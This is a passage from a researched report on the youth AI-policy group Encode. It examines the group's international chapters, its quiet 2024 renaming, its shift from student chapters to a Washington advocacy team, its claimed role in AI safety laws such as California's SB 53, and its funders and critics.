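Evidence for other countries is limited. There are some signs of groups in France, Canada, the Netherlands, India, Egypt and South Korea, and the 2026 forum adds venues in Ghana, Kazakhstan, the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Together these make ten countries, a third of the number Encode claimed, though a venue is weaker evidence of Encode's presence in a country than a chapter is.

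Encode wrote on its chapters page that members were "standing up to techno-authoritarianism in Egypt", but did not explain how. It may have left out details to protect students who could get into trouble for opposing state surveillance, or it may have had little to report. The former chapter director's account of meetings with the Egypt and Korea chapters, from about 2022, is evidence that both existed but not of what they achieved.

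In 2024 Encode Justice listed its director of international affairs in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, although the director was a first-year student at the University of Virginia. The listing doesn't establish that Tanzania had a chapter. In Latin America, the AI Safety Initiative, a student group at UC Chile, signed the AI 2030 platform, but outside groups could sign it without joining the network.

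## What changed for the chapters when Encode Justice became Encode

Encode Justice shortened its name to Encode around the end of 2024, apparently without announcing the change. This rough date comes from links in its recruitment document for volunteers abroad, which show that it uploaded its white papers on autonomous weapons to a site under the old name in October 2024 and was uploading reports to a site under the new name by January 2025.

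Press releases from those months mix the two names. In December 2024, Encode used the new name in the body of a release about a petition and the old one in the "About" paragraph at the end. A statement from around October 2024 has only the new name, so the change may have begun earlier, though Encode could have edited the statement when it moved to the new site. By 5 February 2025, an outside funder was also using the new name. The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund's *RT Youth Power Fund Selects New Cohort of Youth Leaders* (2025) listed "Encode" among the groups whose grants the fund had renewed.

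The chapters kept the old name longer, at least in directories. The Electronic Frontier Alliance still listed Encode Justice OR in March 2025, and EFF still listed Encode Justice GA that November.

Encode does not seem to have published a reason for dropping "Justice" from its name. This is a little surprising, because it had described the name on its 2024 website as "a guiding philosophy" of encoding justice and safety into technology. Perhaps "justice" sounded too left-wing for the Republicans Encode was trying to persuade. By December 2024 it was campaigning for a bill co-written by Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, and its allies included the conservative American Principles Project. But that is a guess, and the organisation may have just wanted a shorter name.

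### From youth movement to advocacy team

After the name change, the organisation still called itself a youth or student group for most of the next year, although not to every audience.

| Date | Occasion | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Encode Justice's website | "world's first and largest youth movement for human-centered AI" |
| December 2024 | Encode's release on deepfakes | "a youth-led organization" |
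| December 2024 | Encode's release on nuclear weapons | "a leading voice in responsible AI development and national security" |
| February 2025 | Encode's statement on the Paris AI summit | "the leading global youth voice" |
| August 2026 | Encode's home page | "a small advocacy team" |

The two descriptions from December 2024 suggest that Encode emphasised its young members when the subject was children's safety but did not mention them when the subject was defence. In September 2025, the University of Illinois event listing *Encode AI* (Center for Global Studies, 2025) still described it as a "student-led non-profit". Its president, Revanur, was then a student at Stanford, but most of the senior staff had already graduated.

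By August 2026 Encode's home page no longer featured its young members. Encode said there that it aimed to make AI work "for the American people", an odd fit for a network that had claimed members in 30 countries.

Encode's team pages show that two student directors left the central office between March and May 2026. In March, Encode listed nine people, including these two and Revanur, who was also a student. The director of public education had built and expanded the chapter programme over nearly four years, and the director of international affairs had a job that included building a community of young people abroad. By May, Encode listed seven people, and neither director was among them. They may have kept helping as volunteers, but nobody on the page had taken over their duties.

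Encode's website listed ten people in August 2026. Another lawyer, a director of California policy, three policy advisors and an operations associate had joined the president, two co-executive directors and general counsel. None of their biographies mentions running chapters or recruiting students. Seven of the ten worked in Washington, D.C., and Revanur was in San Francisco. On the 2024 website, a member had praised Encode Justice's grassroots work and described most AI policy groups as "cloistered away in Silicon Valley or DC".

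Revanur explained the shift in a late May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. She said it was hard to turn the efforts of "uncompensated high school and college-age volunteers" into political results. The network could get people in a particular state to act, or to call their members of Congress, but she thought the benefits did not justify the resources required.

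Revanur's verdict is more believable because it is unflattering to something she built. But she was defending the strategy that replaced it, and she gave no figures and named no failed campaign. The interviewer suggested that a grassroots approach might work better now that the public is so angry about AI. Revanur replied that people's views on AI are too varied, and often too vague, for her to claim to speak for them. Encode now brings together groups that already have firm views, such as child-safety organisations and parents who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, and lets them speak for themselves.

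This is a good argument against claiming to represent a whole generation, but a weaker one against having chapters. The North Carolina chapter had collected students' accounts of surveillance in their schools, much like the first-hand testimony Encode now seeks from parents.

Qureshi (2026), the interviewer, wrote in a summary that Encode "pivoted" from its student network to coalitions, but neither the summary nor the interview gives a date for the decision. The change was probably gradual, since paid staff were already leading the work in Congress in December 2024 and the organisation was still recruiting for its chapters in November 2025.

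### Whether the chapters still exist

The latest known sign of a central chapter programme is the November 2025 chapters page, which had a map and an invitation to start a chapter. Encode's home page had neither in August 2026. It had a general contact form for people who wanted to get involved, which a student hoping to start a chapter would presumably have had to use.

Encode does not seem to have announced that it was closing the programme, and its website is an imperfect guide to whether the chapters are still active. The page for Encode's *80,000 Hours Podcast* (2026) still had placeholder Latin text instead of acknowledgements. Encode could also have left a chapters page online long after the chapters stopped meeting, or forgotten to link to one still in use.

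Still, Encode most likely ended its US chapter programme, or let it lapse, between November 2025 and May 2026, given the absence of chapters from the home page, the departure of both student directors from the team page and Revanur's use of the past tense. Individual chapters may have continued, since Encode Justice had always called them autonomous, but there seems to be no public record of a US chapter operating in 2026.

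The groups abroad left more evidence of activity, since Encode Canada and Encode Africa both ran events in 2026. It is unclear how closely they were still tied to the Washington office, because its team page listed no one responsible for them after the director of international affairs left.

### Chapters and the laws that Encode claims

Encode's staff biographies and home page credit the organisation with helping to pass several laws. These are the main ones on AI safety and deepfakes:

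- California's SB 53 (2025) requires companies that develop the most advanced AI models to disclose their safety measures, and protects employees who report risks.
- New York's RAISE Act (2025) also requires disclosure, and gives these companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.
- The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and makes platforms remove them.
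- Illinois' SB 315 (2026) requires outside auditors to check the companies' safety practices.

No chapter has a documented role in any of them. Encode came closest to claiming one on its November 2025 chapters page, where it said that members were "advancing AI safety bills in California" but did not name a bill or say what the members had done. In the 2024 version of that sentence, Encode Justice mentioned "school surveillance in New Jersey" instead. Encode had therefore updated the example to match the central office's new priority, but the California chapter's featured project was still a student summit on AI startups.

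Encode has described its part in SB 53 more fully than its part in any other law. In California, an outside organisation can co-sponsor a bill and help negotiate its text. Encode did this for SB 53 and for SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode's negotiators had fought to keep a secure channel through which employees can warn the state about risky models that companies use internally. They also had to give up a requirement for outside audits. She gave much of the credit to Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, and said that the coalition for SB 1047 had helped prepare the legislature for SB 53. She mentioned labour unions and Hollywood actors when describing that coalition, but not students.

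Negotiating a bill line by line requires lawyers and policy staff who are available at short notice, and it would be hard for high-school students to do. Encode has since hired as its director of California policy the legislative staffer who led the work on SB 53 inside the legislature. Students may still have phoned legislators or written letters during the campaign, as they did against Proposition 25, but Encode has not published an account of this.

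Less is documented about New York. Revanur credited the RAISE Act to its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, and Encode credits one of its co-executive directors with helping to advance the bill. The New York chapter's entry on the 2025 chapters page is about civil liberties and does not mention the act.

The campaign for the TAKE IT DOWN Act seems the most likely place to find chapter work, because it included what Encode called a "grassroots petition drive". Encode ran it with Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, and more than 30 organisations signed a joint letter to House leaders. The organisers expected the petition to gather thousands of signatures within a week. Encode mentioned its 1,300 young members at the end of its press release about the petition, but did not say whether any of them had collected signatures.

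Encode also claims credit for a provision in the 2025 defence budget law on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In its release, Encode credits a coalition of former defence officials, arms-control experts and AI safety researchers, who worked with the House and Senate armed services committees. The University of Illinois listing presented the provision as an achievement of a "student-led" group, so readers might think that students in the chapters had worked on it.

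Some of Encode Justice's earlier claims are closer to the chapters' usual work. On its 2024 website, it said it had contributed to local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle, among other places. It did not say whether chapters were involved or, if so, which ones.

### Who paid for the work, and what critics say

In August 2026, Encode named seven institutional funders, along with individual donors, but gave no amounts. Four were the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the We Are Family Foundation and America's Promise Alliance. Two others, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. The seventh, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, is the only one with a published range for its grants.

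That fund gave 18 groups between $50,000 and $125,000 each for one year in 2025. It described Encode as a coalition of young activists with "a global network of volunteers", so the network was still part of the case for funding the organisation after the name change. The fund supports only 501(c)(3) charities, but Congress.wiki lists Encode AI Corporation as a 501(c)(4), so the grant probably went to a related charity or to a sponsor that handled the money for Encode. According to Congress.wiki, the corporation has also hired a lobbying firm, HillNorth, though its latest filing reported no spending.

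It is unclear whether any of this money reached the chapters. In 2024, Encode Justice told donors that their gifts would help support its "advocacy, workshops, events, and chapter network", without saying how much went to each. Revanur said the volunteers were unpaid. Chapters benefited from work the central team organised, such as teaching material and meetings with lawmakers, and grants may have paid for some of it. There is no public record of a grant to an individual chapter or of a chapter's budget.

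InfluenceWatch criticises the organisation mainly for its political connections. Its profile, which mostly describes 2023, calls the Omidyar Network "left-leaning" and says the sponsor that handled Encode Justice's finances was partly a project of March On, which it calls a left-wing advocacy group. It also notes that Revanur had been a campaign intern for Cori Bush, a Democratic member of Congress.

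These connections are relevant to the organisation's origins, but they do not show that funders chose its positions. They also describe the Encode of 2026 less well, since it now works with conservative family groups and helped pass a bill that Cruz introduced. Some of the older funding remains, however, as the Omidyar Network is one of the 12 backers of the Youth Power Fund.

InfluenceWatch also accuses the group of seeking "censorship" of AI, but this charge is weaker. The demands it lists are for audits, transparency about how AI affects decisions, and limits on surveillance. A critic could reasonably object to the cost of such rules, but InfluenceWatch does not explain how restricting what companies and governments do with AI would suppress anyone's speech. Revanur has said that Encode's general counsel checks child-safety bills for conflicts with free speech before the organisation supports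 them.

Encode responds to questions about its independence by saying that it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies. The rule would keep the companies it lobbies against from funding it directly. It is less strict about indirect money, since Pinterest, a corporation, is another backer of the Youth Power Fund. Encode could fairly reply that a steering committee that included young people chose the fund's grantees, and that Pinterest is not one of the companies SB 53 was written for.
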